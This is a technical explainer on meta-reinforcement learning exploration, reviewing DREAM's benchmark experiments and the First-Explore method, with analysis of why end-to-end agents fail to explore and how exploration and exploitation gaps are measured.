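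T may also be far longer than the episode that a benchmark allows. In a shorter episode, gathering the most information can mean missing the most useful information. Suppose a cook has time to learn only one of two facts: which of two cupboards holds the pots, or which of eight jars holds the right spice. Using the right cupboard earns a reward of 0.9, and using the right jar earns another 0.1. If z records both facts in full, learning the jar provides 3 bits and learning the cupboard provides only 1, so an explorer that maximizes mutual information looks for the spice. The cook then has to guess the cupboard and averages 0.55. Looking for the pots would raise the average to about 0.91. E-RL² would learn to look for the pots if it trained successfully, because its objective is the later return itself.

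*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes an alternative that supplements the ordinary reward with a bonus for identifying the task and reduces the bonus to zero during training. The final stage of training is then end to end, so the bonus cannot permanently distort what the agent explores.

With a fixed λ, the encoder may drop a fact whose effect on the return is smaller than the penalty for recording it, so the first step of the proof requires a bottleneck that never lowers the return. The exploration policy may also skip a fact that takes many steps to find, because the penalty c adds up with each step.

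The proposition also requires that the networks can represent the optimal policies and that training finds them, so it describes DREAM's objectives, not its learning speed. The sample-complexity theorem covers learning speed, but only for the bandit. Performance on new tasks also depends on having enough training tasks. An agent trained in three kitchens might decode the records from all three perfectly and still misread the record from a fourth. The Stanford AI Lab post accordingly claims optimal behaviour only with enough data and sufficiently expressive policies.

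### Measuring identification and execution

DREAM makes it easy to compare an agent's performance with and without the need to identify the task, because the executor accepts an encoding from either the encoder or the decoder. The executor's return on a training task is an informed score when it uses the encoder's z and the ordinary result when it uses the decoder's estimate. The difference between these returns is the identification gap. The comparison is fair because the executor has trained on both kinds of encoding.

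The decoder's error measures identification whether or not the executor succeeds in the current episode. In the four kitchens, the squared distance fell from 4 to 0.04, so exploration removed 99% of the initial error. The final error alone would be misleading, because if the encoder gave every kitchen the same encoding, the decoder could predict it perfectly without any exploration. This might happen early in training, before the executor has learned to use any facts about the kitchen. Experimenters should therefore also report the initial error and check that the executor does well with true encodings.

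A large final error could still mean either that the explorer missed the relevant cupboard or that it opened the cupboard but the decoder misread the record. To find out which, the experimenter can inspect the records or train a new decoder on them. If the new decoder predicts z accurately, the explorer had found the information.

These measurements work only on training tasks, like any informed score based on arbitrary IDs, because a new task has no true encoding to give the executor or to compare with the estimate. They might extend to new tasks if the encoder took a description of the task, such as the ingredients' locations, and generalized well.

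### Does the task ID give DREAM an unfair advantage?

The Stanford slides list the need for a task identifier as DREAM's drawback. As in the bandit, any advantage over methods that learn without one, such as E-RL², could come from the extra information as well as from a better objective. The ID is an arbitrary number, but it lets the training program group trials from the same task. The executor can then practise in one kitchen repeatedly without having to recognize it each time.

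Liu and colleagues reply that IDs are easy to provide, because researchers usually choose the training tasks and can number them. The agent doesn't need the numbers at test time. Numbering assumes that the training program can tell one task from another, which is reasonable for a simulator that loads one of a fixed set of kitchens. The assumption is less obviously reasonable for a robot that trains in people's homes, where the owners move things around and nobody records when one task has become another.

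The numbering could also mistakenly give each kitchen three different IDs. The bottleneck should limit the harm, because encoding the three IDs differently would increase the penalty without raising the return. Training should therefore tend to give them the same encoding, and the explorer would not have to look for a difference that doesn't exist.

Giving the same ID to two different tasks could do more damage. If kitchens with pots on the left and on the right shared an ID, z could not encode where the pots were, so the explorer would get no reward for finding them. Arbitrary IDs would also be a problem if a simulator generated a new task for every trial, because the encoder would never receive the same ID in two trials and could not learn what it stood for.

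Descriptive IDs would avoid the last problem but would give the training program more information. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) defends using such privileged information on the grounds that it is naturally available in meta-RL training. In its experiments, agents did better when they learned to predict a structured description, such as an instruction or a goal's location, than when they predicted the training task's ID. DREAM may suffer less from arbitrary IDs because its decoder predicts a learned encoding, which can place similar tasks close together, but the 2019 paper's experiments did not test this. The Stanford AI Lab post also suggests replacing arbitrary IDs with natural language or images.

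## DREAM's grid worlds and sign-reading task: which agents identified the task

DREAM's theoretical guarantees cover perfectly trained agents and a bandit small enough to store in a table, so experiments are needed to test whether its objectives also work for neural networks that learn imperfectly. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) published the main experiments in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, the final version of the DREAM paper. They built four benchmarks and compared DREAM with four other methods. Two of those methods also use task IDs in training, which helps to show whether the IDs alone explain DREAM's results.

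### Why the existing benchmarks were unsuitable

Two popular meta-reinforcement learning benchmarks at the time were Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm handles objects, and a set of running tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in an earlier workshop version of the paper that the tasks within these benchmarks differ mainly in what they reward. For example, one task might reward a simulated animal for running slowly and another for running fast. The agent can best find out which speed earns the reward by running at different speeds, so it explores by trying the same behaviours it will later need.

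Suppose an agent loses one point for every metre per second between its speed and the target. If it runs at 3 metres per second and loses 1 point, the target must be 2 or 4, and trying one more speed shows which. A benchmark like this can have a large gap between V\* and the no-exploration return, since an agent that doesn't know the target will often run at the wrong speed. But the benchmark hardly tests exploration, because almost any attempt at the task also identifies it. To test identification separately, a benchmark has to require an action that an agent would never take if it already knew the task.

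Liu and colleagues designed their benchmarks to have this property. They also added distractions, informative objects and, in one case, camera images. In most of the experiments, the instruction for each scored episode is a visible goal, such as a place to reach or a recipe to cook, so the agent has to find out what any of the possible goals might require.

### Buses, a map, fridges and a sign

| Benchmark | What varies between tasks | Number of tasks | Good exploration |
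|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting bus | Where four coloured and four grey buses go | 576 | Ride three coloured buses |
| Map | Where four coloured buses go | 24 | Touch the map |
| Cooking | Which ingredient is in each of three fridges | 64 | Look in the fridges |
| Sign reading | The colour named on a sign | 3 | Walk round a barrier and read the sign |

The first three benchmarks are grid worlds with episodes of 20 steps. In distracting bus, the goal is one of four marked squares, and each coloured bus takes the agent close to a different square. The agent loses 0.1 at every step until it reaches the goal, which earns 1 and ends the episode. The agent can always walk to the goal, but the right bus is faster. The grey buses go to places that are never useful. The coloured buses can be arranged in 24 ways and so can the grey ones, which makes 576 tasks. An agent that has ridden three coloured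 buses can work out where the fourth goes.

The map benchmark uses the same reward, but one square contains a map. When the agent touches the map, its observation includes a number that identifies the current arrangement of the buses, so the agent can learn the arrangement from one touch instead of three rides.

In the cooking task, each fridge holds one of four ingredients, and the agent must pick up the ingredient to see what it is. The goal is a recipe that names two ingredients in order. The agent earns 0.25 for each of four stages: picking up the first ingredient, putting it in the pot, and doing the same with the second. It loses 0.1 per step and another 0.25 if it picks up a wrong ingredient, so an agent that guesses which fridge to open in a scored episode can lose much of its reward.

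The sign-reading task takes place in a three-dimensional room, which the agent sees as 80 × 60 pixel images. Liu and colleagues adapted it from the paper that introduced IMPORT and made it harder by adding objects and the sign. The agent starts on the far side of a barrier from the sign, which reads "blue", "red" or "green". The goal specifies whether to collect a key or a block, and the sign gives the colour. The agent receives a reward of 1 for collecting the right object, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for everything else.

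An agent that picks the right shape but guesses the colour is right one time in three, so its average reward is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. Avoiding every object earns 0, so that is the best policy until the agent has read the sign.

### The other methods

Three of the agents compared with DREAM are trained end to end, so only the reward from scored episodes can teach them where to look. One is E-RL², the variant of RL² that ignores rewards from exploration episodes. The second, IMPORT, gives its policy an encoding of the task ID in half of the training trials and a summary of the agent's own experience in the other half. It also trains the summary to resemble the encoding, so that the policy can eventually do without the ID. The third, VariBAD, trains its memory to predict the environment's next state and reward. The extra training in IMPORT and VariBAD affects how the agent represents what it has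 seen, but doesn't reward it for seeking more information.

PEARL, the fourth method, uses decoupled training and explores by Thompson sampling. The agent picks a possible task at random, favouring those it considers more likely, acts as if its guess were correct, and then updates its beliefs based on what happened. Liu and colleagues calculated the average return that Thompson sampling would earn with a perfect policy for every task and perfectly accurate beliefs, rather than training a PEARL agent. This return is an upper bound on PEARL's final performance.

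Even this ideal agent would never consult the map. Under Thompson sampling, it guesses how the buses are arranged and follows the best policy for that arrangement, which goes straight to the right bus without checking the map. It would not read the sign either, because an agent that believes the colour is blue goes directly to the blue object. More training cannot help, since none of the policies it can choose from includes consulting the map or reading the sign.

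An agent that acts on a guess can still learn something about the task. One bus ride reduces the 24 possible arrangements of the coloured buses to six, and three rides leave only one. In the sign task, suppose the agent sees the reward for the object it collects while exploring. It guesses the colour correctly one time in three and then earns 1 in the scored episode. Otherwise, it picks between the two remaining colours and averages 0. Its overall average is 1/3, while an agent that reads the sign can earn close to 1. Thompson sampling could rule out more guesses with more exploration episodes, so the size of its disadvantage depends partly on there being only one.

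### What the agents did and earned

Each test trial had one exploration episode and one scored episode. Liu and colleagues averaged scored returns over 100 test trials and trained each method with three random seeds. They report that DREAM's returns were 90% higher overall than the other methods' and that only DREAM came close to the optimum on all four benchmarks.

The trained agents also explored very differently, as Liu and colleagues show with animations and descriptions on their project page and in the paper:

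| Agent | Distracting bus | Cooking | Sign reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | Rides three coloured buses | Checks all three fridges | Reads the sign |
| E-RL² | Ends the exploration episode at once | Checks one fridge | Doesn't read it |
| IMPORT | Ends the exploration episode at once | Checks one fridge | Doesn't read it |
| VariBAD | Rarely rides coloured buses | Rarely checks fridges | Doesn't read it |

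In the map benchmark, DREAM went to the map and then ended the exploration episode, though in one illustrated episode it also took an unnecessary bus ride. The end-to-end agents rarely visited the map. VariBAD learned more slowly than the other two end-to-end agents on both bus benchmarks. It needed about 3 million training steps to match the suboptimal returns that they reached within 1 million by walking to the goal.

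On cooking, DREAM's return was 3.8 times E-RL²'s. This ratio is hard to interpret because returns on this benchmark can be negative, so the position of zero is somewhat arbitrary. For example, returns of 0.38 and 0.10 have a ratio of 3.8, but adding one point to both would reduce the ratio to about 1.25 without changing the difference. On the sign task, the end-to-end agents earned close to 0, so a ratio would be almost meaningless. The headline figures also changed between versions of the paper. The workshop version by Liu and colleagues gives 80% and a factor of three. The behaviour in the table is better evidence of what the agents learned.

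Liu and colleagues, who proposed both DREAM and the setting with visible goals, also tested whether visible goals favour DREAM. They used a version of cooking with no visible recipe, so the agent has to infer it from rewards, and raised the number of ingredients to seven. DREAM again learned to check the fridges and earned about twice as much reward as E-RL², the next best method.

### The no-exploration line

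Either clumsy movement or poor exploration could cause a low return on these benchmarks. To help tell them apart, Liu and colleagues plotted the no-exploration return as a reference line. E-RL² and IMPORT finished level with this line on distracting bus and map, and E-RL² finished only slightly above it on cooking.

On the bus benchmarks, an agent reaches the line by walking to the goal along a short route, so these agents can clearly navigate. They don't get the extra return that knowledge of the buses would bring.

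In the distracting bus animations, this shortfall occurs because E-RL² and IMPORT end the exploration episode immediately and so gather no information to use in the scored episode. The failure is partial in the cooking animation, where the agent checks one fridge but still doesn't know where to find the purple ingredient the recipe calls for. In the scored episode, it takes a green one by mistake and is penalized.

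These observations show that the trained agents do not identify the task, but not how they would perform if they had the missing information. An experimenter could test this by giving E-RL² a record of three bus rides and checking whether it then takes the right bus. If it kept walking, it would also need to learn how to use the buses, as the coupling explanation predicts.

The sign task shows why an end-to-end agent can stay at this level for so long. Early in training, an agent that touches objects loses more than it gains, so it learns to avoid them. It then earns 0 whether or not it has read the sign, so it no longer has an incentive to read. To learn that reading helps, it would have to walk round the barrier in the exploration episode and then, in the scored episode, approach an object it has learned to avoid. It would have to do this often enough to connect the sign's word with the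 object's colour.

Stanford AI Lab reports that in the first version of this experiment, which had two colours instead of three, the end-to-end agents failed to read the sign even when they could observe rewards during the exploration episode. DREAM learned to read it without seeing rewards in that episode.

### IMPORT with and without the task ID

IMPORT separates identification from execution most directly in these experiments, because the same policy can receive either the task ID or a summary of its own experience. On cooking, IMPORT succeeds when it receives the ID and fails when it doesn't. Most of its shortfall is therefore an identification gap, although Liu and colleagues describe this result in words and do not give the informed score or the ordinary return.

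The result shows that IMPORT can carry ingredients to the pot in the right order when it has an ID from which it has learned where they are. Without the ID, it does worse than E-RL², which never receives one. Because the IDs are arbitrary, IMPORT's success with them holds only for the training kitchens, whose contents it may have memorized.

Liu and colleagues suggest that IMPORT fails because its summary of experience ends up far from its encoding of the ID, even though the training objective should bring the two together. The network may be bad at summarizing experience, or the experience may not contain enough information to identify the task. The exploration behaviour suggests the second explanation. After looking in one of three fridges, an agent has narrowed the 64 possible kitchens to 16. No single summary can match the encodings of all 16, so the training objective can at best produce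 a compromise between them.

This also complicates the usual account of the coupling problem, in which exploration earns no credit because the agent can't yet execute. IMPORT learns to execute, but only when the task information comes as an ID encoding. If a good exploration record produces an unfamiliar summary, the policy may respond badly and the exploration still earns no credit. Teaching an agent to execute from IDs is therefore not enough to teach it to explore, unless it can also execute from the information it gathers itself.

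The comparison with DREAM is informative because the two methods have much in common. Both have task IDs in training, train the policy on two sources of task information, and reduce the squared distance between an encoding of experience and an encoding of the ID. DREAM also rewards its explorer for reducing that distance, so the explorer can earn reward by opening the next fridge. The methods differ in other ways, including DREAM's bottleneck and its separate network for exploring, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. But it shows that access to task IDs isn't sufficient, which partly answers the objection that DREAM does better only because it has more information.

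### Removing the bottleneck

Liu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison for the information bottleneck by removing it from DREAM on distracting bus while keeping the separate exploration objective. The agent then spent part of the exploration episode on grey buses and ran out of time to try all the coloured ones, which reduced its return.

A calculation in bits shows why the grey buses are tempting. The full task ID contains about 9.2 bits of information, and half of them concern the grey buses. The first ride on a coloured bus reduces 24 possible arrangements to six and so provides 2 bits. A second coloured ride leaves two arrangements and provides 1.6 bits, but a first ride on a grey bus would provide 2. An agent that wants to know the whole ID as quickly as possible would take the grey bus next. (DREAM's reward depends on distances between encodings and not directly on bits, so the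 numbers only illustrate the incentive.)

This agent avoids the coupling problem because it has a separate reward for exploring, and it explores actively. It learns a lot about which numbered task it is in but too little about the coloured buses, which are all that matter for the return. It might score highly on a test that measured only how well an agent recognizes the task ID.

The encodings show more directly what the full version of DREAM identified. Liu and colleagues plotted them with t-SNE, which turns long lists of numbers into points on a page and tries to keep similar lists close together. The tasks in distracting bus formed 24 clusters, one for each arrangement of the coloured buses. Tasks that differed only in their grey buses shared a cluster, so the encoder had discarded the distracting information.

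The researchers also tracked the decoder's estimate during one exploration episode, using a t-SNE plot. The estimate stayed near the average of the clusters that were still possible, and by the end only one cluster remained. This shows the agent narrowing down the task step by step, before it has earned any reward. The plot supports the account of how DREAM explores, but t-SNE can distort distances, and a single episode doesn't measure how often DREAM succeeds.

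Liu and colleagues also tried three values for each of DREAM's three additional settings. Returns were near-optimal on all four benchmarks except when the weight of the bottleneck, λ, was 3, the highest value they tried. This fits the concern that a heavily weighted bottleneck can make the encoder drop useful facts. The small penalty per exploratory step wasn't essential, since DREAM also did well without it.

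The researchers also tested DREAM with duplicate task IDs, giving every map task three IDs and choosing one at random in each training trial. DREAM still reached the optimal return of 0.8 after 1 million steps.

### How much weight the results can bear

Three seeds are enough to show a difference as large as reading or not reading a sign, but not to estimate how often end-to-end training fails. If E-RL² learned to read the sign in one training run out of five, three runs would all fail about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Bad luck is a less likely explanation because IMPORT and VariBAD fail too. If all three methods had the same one-in-five chance, nine independent runs would all fail only about 13% of the time.

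Liu and colleagues reimplemented the end-to-end methods with the same deep Q-learning algorithm as DREAM and, where possible, the same network design and settings. This makes it easier to attribute differences between the methods to their training objectives, but it could put a method at a disadvantage if it works better with another algorithm or different settings.

Liu and colleagues changed VariBAD the most. The original represents the agent's uncertainty about the task as a probability distribution. They fixed the spread of this distribution at a tiny value and dropped a term that normally regulates it, because these changes either made no difference or improved performance in their tests. In the sign task, they also removed the part that predicts the next state, since predicting whole images was too difficult. These choices are reasonable, but a poor result for this version is only indirect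 evidence about the original.

Discounting is a smaller detail that might discourage end-to-end agents from exploring. All the methods discount later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. If the discount runs across the whole trial, 20 steps of exploration reduce the value of a later reward by about 18%. An agent that hasn't yet learned to use the buses would then have a slight reason to end the exploration episode early, as E-RL² and IMPORT learned to do. Repeating the experiment without discounting between episodes would show whether this matters.

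None of these concerns affects the bound on PEARL, because the bound involves no training. It is the most reliable comparison but also the narrowest, because it shows only that Thompson sampling explores poorly when the useful action is one an informed agent would skip. Liu and colleagues built all four benchmarks around such actions. DREAM might have little or no advantage on a speed-running task, where attempting the task is already good exploration.

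The results are also from 2021 and reflect the networks and training methods of that time. An independent retest would be most useful if it tuned each comparator separately and used many more seeds.

There is less evidence about new tasks than about exploration. The researchers held out one of the 64 kitchens in the cooking task, and DREAM did nearly as well as possible there. But the agent had seen each fridge with the same contents in 15 training kitchens, so the test kitchen was only a new combination of fridge contents it had already seen. The first version of the paper had a somewhat broader test, with seven ingredients, about 1% of the tasks held out and about 5% of the recipes held out. DREAM was near-optimal there too, while RL² failed on the new recipes.

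The sign-reading environment has only three tasks, so it tests whether an agent can learn to seek out a visual clue but barely tests whether the agent can generalize to new clues. An agent that can read "blue", "red" and "green" would not have learned how to respond to "yellow". The map is similarly limited because the network learns a separate representation for each number the map can show, and it would not have learned one for a number absent from training.

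The paper is unclear about which distracting bus tasks were new to the agent at test time. Liu and colleagues write that they hold out most of the IDs during training, then add that "552 are held-out for meta-training". The first phrase suggests that the agent trained on 24 tasks and was tested on 552 new ones, which would be impressive generalization. The second could mean that they set 552 tasks aside for training and tested on the other 24.

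The plot of the encodings shows every possible ID, grouped into 24 orderly clusters. If the encoder treats each ID as an arbitrary label, it can't correctly place an ID that was absent from training. The plot therefore fits better with 552 training tasks, although it doesn't settle the question. With that many, the agent would probably have seen every arrangement of the coloured buses in training, and the test tasks would mostly have combined those arrangements with grey buses in new ways.

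## First-Explore: when exploring costs reward

In DREAM's experiments the exploration episode was free, so an agent that explored badly lost only the chance to do better later. When every episode counts towards the score, exploring can also cost reward. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, argue that this cost can train an agent out of exploring altogether. Their revised version of 2024, which has new experiments, gives two conditions for the failure:

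- **A.** The highest total reward requires exploratory actions that give up immediate reward.
- **B.** Those actions pay off only if good exploitation reliably follows. If it doesn't, exploring lowers the total.

The simplest example is a bandit with ten levers and 100 pulls, all of which count toward the total reward. The first lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the other nine has an average reward that varies between tasks, with a mean of 0 across tasks. The best of those nine usually gives much more than 0.5, so a good player tries them all and then keeps pulling the best one.

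An untrained agent may find an excellent lever, but it has not yet learned to pull it again. Each pull of an unknown lever earns it 0 on average, while each pull of the safe lever earns 0.5, so training makes it pull unknown levers less often. Once it pulls only the safe lever, it never finds a better one, so it cannot learn to return to one.

### What a new square costs

Norman and Clune's second environment, the Dark Treasure Room, allows an exact calculation. The room is a 9 × 9 grid, and the agent sees only its own coordinates. It starts in the middle and takes nine steps per episode, for ten episodes. Eight objects lie on random squares, each with a value drawn uniformly between −4 and 2. The agent collects an object's value by stepping on its square. The objects reappear in the same places in the next episode.

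The average object is worth −1. A third of the objects have positive values, because 2 of the 6 units between −4 and 2 lie above zero, and those objects are worth 1 on average. An agent that steps on a new object therefore loses 1 on average. If it goes back only when the object turned out to be positive, it gains 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 on average in each later episode. After n later episodes, the object has brought in

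−1 + n/3

which is positive only if n is more than 3.

This assumes that the agent always goes back when it should. Suppose it does so only with probability p. After finding an object in the first episode, the agent has nine episodes left for return visits, so the object's average value is −1 + 9p/3, or 3p − 1. An agent that always returns when it should gains 2 per object on average, and one that does so less than a third of the time loses by exploring. At the start of training, p is close to zero and the loss is close to 1. The loss can be larger, since an untrained agent may also return to objects it should avoid.

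### How this differs from the coupling problem

The coupling problem also begins with an agent that can't yet execute the task, but it arises even when exploring doesn't reduce reward, as in the one-step bandit. In a treasure room, an agent with the same lack of skill earns less reward by exploring than by standing still, so training on reward discourages exploration.

One change to the scoring separates the two problems. E-RL² ignores the rewards in exploration episodes, which removes the push but leaves the coupling.

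First-Explore has the same limit. In the original version of the paper, Norman and Clune acknowledge that the agent must learn exploration and exploitation together. They expect this to work when some training tasks are easy enough for the agent's current abilities. The agent can then learn crude exploitation from random exploration, use that to learn slightly better exploration, and so on.

### Two policies and a switch

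First-Explore trains an explore policy and an exploit policy. The explore policy plays a series of episodes on one task and remembers them all. After each episode, the exploit policy receives the record so far and plays one episode of its own, which is not added to the record. The exploit policy learns to earn a high return in that episode, and the explore policy learns to help it do so. The explore policy's own rewards don't count in its training.

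The original version defines the value of an exploration episode τ, given an earlier record c, as

value of τ = E[exploit return given c and τ] − E[exploit return given c]

The second term doesn't depend on τ, so training can ignore it. If the explorer steps on a trap worth −3 and then finds a treasure worth 2, its own return is −1, but if the exploiter then walks straight to the treasure, the explorer gets credit for a return of 2.

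In their experiments, Norman and Clune trained both policies to imitate their own successes. An exploration episode becomes a training example if the exploit episode after it beats the best exploit return so far on that task, and an exploit episode becomes one if it equals or beats that return. A useless episode sometimes becomes an example by luck, but Norman and Clune expect this selection to be right on average. The two policies share a transformer and differ only in its last layer.

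Neither policy would earn a high total reward alone, since one ignores reward and the other doesn't seek information. First-Explore therefore combines them after training. It tries different values of k on new tasks, exploring for the first k episodes and exploiting for the rest, and keeps the k with the highest average total reward. The reward lost to exploring matters only at this stage, when the exploit policy is already competent. With E-RL², the designers must fix k before training.

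### The scores, and what an agent could earn without exploring

The third environment, Ray Maze, is harder to navigate. The agent moves through a random maze using 15 distance readings and can see three goals. Each goal has a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives −1, and the agent can't tell which by looking. Only the first goal it reaches in an episode counts, and a trial lasts four episodes.

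Norman and Clune calculate an upper bound for this maze. On average, a first visit to a goal yields a reward of −0.4, and each later episode then yields 0.3. Visiting a goal in the first episode is therefore worth −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5. If that goal was bad, which happens 70% of the time, trying another in the second episode is worth −0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. Trying a new goal in the third episode is worth −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, so the agent should stop looking. The best possible average total is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64.

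The table gives each method's total reward, averaged over five training runs. The second column gives the best total an agent can get without ever using what it finds, as determined by each environment's rules.

| Environment | Without using information | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, safe lever pays 0.5 | 50 | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
| Bandit, safe lever pays 0 | 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
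| Treasure rooms, values −4 to 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure rooms, values 0 to 2 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray Maze | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

On the first bandit, four of the five RL² runs pulled only the safe lever and earned exactly 50. The five runs averaged 56.1, so the fifth must have earned about 80. First-Explore earned about 21 less than the roughly 149 that a player who knew every lever's average would earn. It lost about 13 of that by trying each of the nine unknown levers once, and no agent can avoid most of that loss. First-Explore also beat two hand-designed bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling (123.3) and UCB-1 (116.8), which favours levers it has tried less often.

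In the treasure rooms, First-Explore explored for two episodes and then exploited. It earned a reward of 2.0, more than the 1.78 that Norman and Clune calculate for an agent that explores perfectly for one episode and then exploits perfectly. The same calculation for two exploration episodes gives about 2.96, so First-Explore earned less than it could have.

### Which comparison isolates the cause

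RL² could score low for many reasons, such as a network that is too small or unsuitable settings. Norman and Clune therefore made versions of two environments in which exploring doesn't reduce reward.

The bandit gives the clearest result. When the safe lever's payoff drops from 0.5 to 0, no lever pays more than before, but RL²'s score rises from 56.1 to 117.9. RL² can't earn that much without finding a good lever and returning to it, so it is able to learn both skills. It does better because the safe lever no longer pays more on average than an untried one. First-Explore's score barely changes, from 127.7 to 128.4. It beats RL² on both versions, so part of its advantage has nothing to do with the reward lost by exploring, but its lead is about 72 points when the safe lever pays 0.5 and only about 10 when it pays 0.

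The treasure rooms are a weaker control. When all values lie between 0 and 2, an agent earns reward by stepping on new squares even if it forgets everything. Nine different squares contain 8/9 of an object on average, so walking the same nine squares in all ten episodes earns about 8.9. RL² and HyperX earned less than this, and VariBAD only slightly more. Their scores show that they learned to move once moving increased reward on average, but are little evidence of whether they learned to remember what they found.

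Norman and Clune also tried milder penalties. If the lowest value is about −2.83, an agent needs more than one return visit to recover the loss from trying a new object, so with nine episodes left it would need to return successfully only about one time in nine. First-Explore scored 4.4 in this setting, while RL² scored 0.4, VariBAD 0.7 and HyperX 0.8. A small penalty was therefore enough to keep those three near the score of an agent that stands still. Ray Maze has no version with penalty-free exploration, so its result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

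### What the total hides

The reward for each pull or episode shows how each agent reached its total. On the bandit with a safe lever, First-Explore earns close to 0 for about ten pulls and then jumps to nearly the best possible payoff. Most RL² runs earn 0.5 on every pull, so after ten pulls they would be ahead by about 5 to 0.

In the treasure rooms, the agent's loss in the first episode also measures how much it explores. The agent has no earlier episodes to draw on, and each new square it enters lowers its reward by about 0.1 on average (8/81 of an object per square, at −1 per object), so its average loss is proportional to the number of different squares it enters. An agent that explores well should lose reward at first and gain it back later.

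RL² and VariBAD earn returns near zero in every episode, and a count of their movements shows that they mostly stand still. In Ray Maze, they turn on the spot and never reach a goal, so their return is exactly 0 in every run.

*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced HyperX, which adds a bonus for visiting novel states. The bonus starts high and shrinks to zero by the end of training. In the treasure rooms, HyperX moves far more than RL² or VariBAD, but mostly onto squares it has already visited. It loses a little reward in the first episode, so it does explore somewhat, but then it fails to exploit what it found. Its total reward of −0.2 is the lowest of the four methods, so ranking by total reward would put it behind RL² and VariBAD, which hardly explore.

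HyperX's training curve is also misleading, because its total reward rises steadily towards zero as if the agent were improving. When Norman and Clune trained it for a tenth of the usual time and for ten times the usual time, the rise shrank or stretched to match the length of training. They conclude that the shrinking novelty bonus causes the rise, since the agent enters fewer traps as its incentive to explore disappears. The bonus can help an agent that rarely meets a reward, but here the reward itself discourages exploring, and it is the only incentive left once the bonus is gone.

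These curves don't show whether RL² could exploit a good record if it had one. To test that, an experimenter has to replace one of the two components.

### Replacing the explorer or the exploiter

Norman and Clune made such replacements in the original version of the paper. In that version, the bandit had no safe lever, and the comparison was with an always-exploit agent trained to maximize the return of each episode as it came, as the Adaptive Agent (AdA) does.

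The first comparison used a fixed exploiter, a simple program that read a record of past pulls and chose the lever with the highest expected payoff. Given records from different explorers, it did worse with the always-exploit agent's records than with records of random pulls. With First-Explore's records, it did as well as with records from trying each lever in turn, and then better as the records grew longer. Because the exploiter was the same each time, the differences came from the information in the records.

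They then kept First-Explore's records but replaced its learned exploit policy with a hand-written program, which earned practically the same reward. The learned policy's execution gap on this bandit was therefore close to zero, and only better exploration could improve the score.

In the treasure rooms, the learned exploit policy received records from different explorers and earned more with records that covered more of the room. This test is a little less conclusive because the exploit policy had trained only on First-Explore's records and so might have handled the others badly.

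Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, turned the fixed-exploiter test into a general score. They adapted the treasure rooms for language models, with balls worth 1 to 10 points and a limit of three balls per episode. After each episode, a solver calculates the best route through the balls that the model has found so far. This gives two differences:

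exploration gap = best possible return − solver's return with the model's record

exploitation gap = solver's return with the model's record − model's own return

The first measures what the model has failed to find. Poor execution by the model can't shrink it, as it can the identification gap, because the solver does the executing. The second is the exploitation gap, and a large one doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't exploit. The instructions told the models to explore, so their own returns are low partly because they gave up reward on purpose.

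Models can rank differently on the two scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than Gemini 1.5 Pro (13.1 against 9.9), but the solver earned less with Claude's records than with Gemini's (15.0 against 16.1), because Gemini had found more valuable balls. Only three of the eleven models finished with a clearly smaller exploration gap than a random walk. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can infer little about current ones from the ranking. The scoring method doesn't depend on the model, but it does need a reliable solver. When Grams and colleagues replaced the solver with a language model, they could no longer measure exploration reliably.

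### Is the failure permanent?

Norman and Clune claim that the end-to-end methods fail however long they train. The evidence is good in the treasure rooms, where RL² and VariBAD stopped moving almost immediately and a tenfold longer run didn't help HyperX. It is weaker on the bandit, where one RL² run partly escaped this failure. RL² was also still improving there after 10 hours, so Norman and Clune extended its training to 40. In Ray Maze, First-Explore trained for 75 hours and the other methods for 10. Norman and Clune say that the others had already converged, but they show this in detail only for the treasure rooms.

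They also report p-values below 0.00001 for First-Explore's advantage. The test they name can't give a value below about 0.008 when it compares five runs with five, so they presumably compared something more numerous than runs, such as test tasks. The p-values therefore don't show how often a new training run would fail. The behaviour of the individual runs is more convincing evidence of the advantage.

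*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* seems to contradict the First-Explore results, since its agents learned to explore from reward alone. In a bandit with three levers, the trained agent closed about 70% of the gap between random play and perfect knowledge, compared with 61% for Thompson sampling. But the bandit had no safe lever, so condition A was much weaker. The agent also learned from a fixed dataset of random actions. Normally, an agent that learns to avoid exploring stops producing the experience it needs to improve. This agent kept learning from the other levers whichever one it preferred, so the last step of the failure could not occur. This suggests that the failure depends partly on agents collecting their own training data.

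When exploring means giving up reward, an agent can also explore but stop too soon. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models by RL on bandits, some of them to imitate the UCB algorithm, and reports that these often earned more than UCB itself but could abandon a lever too early after a few poor payoffs. A high average total can therefore hide trials that went badly wrong in this way.

Another remedy is to ignore the early rewards in training, as E-RL² does. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) offers this as an option for a language model that searches for answers over several attempts, and reports that it helped on ASearcher, a task that needs many rounds of searching. Norman and Clune object that E-RL² makes it hard to tell which of several exploration episodes led to a later success. But they did not include E-RL² in their experiments, so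 it is unclear how much of First-Explore's advantage comes from having two policies and how much from ignoring the early rewards.

### Limits of First-Explore

Norman and Clune could not get good results from VariBAD or HyperX on either version of the bandit, even after tuning, so they left both out. They suspect that the continuous range of payoffs is difficult for methods designed and tested on small sets of tasks. The paper's best-controlled result therefore covers only RL². The other methods also ran on existing code with different training algorithms from First-Explore's, so the direct comparison does not isolate the effect of the two policies. Norman and Clune do not claim that First-Explore trains efficiently.

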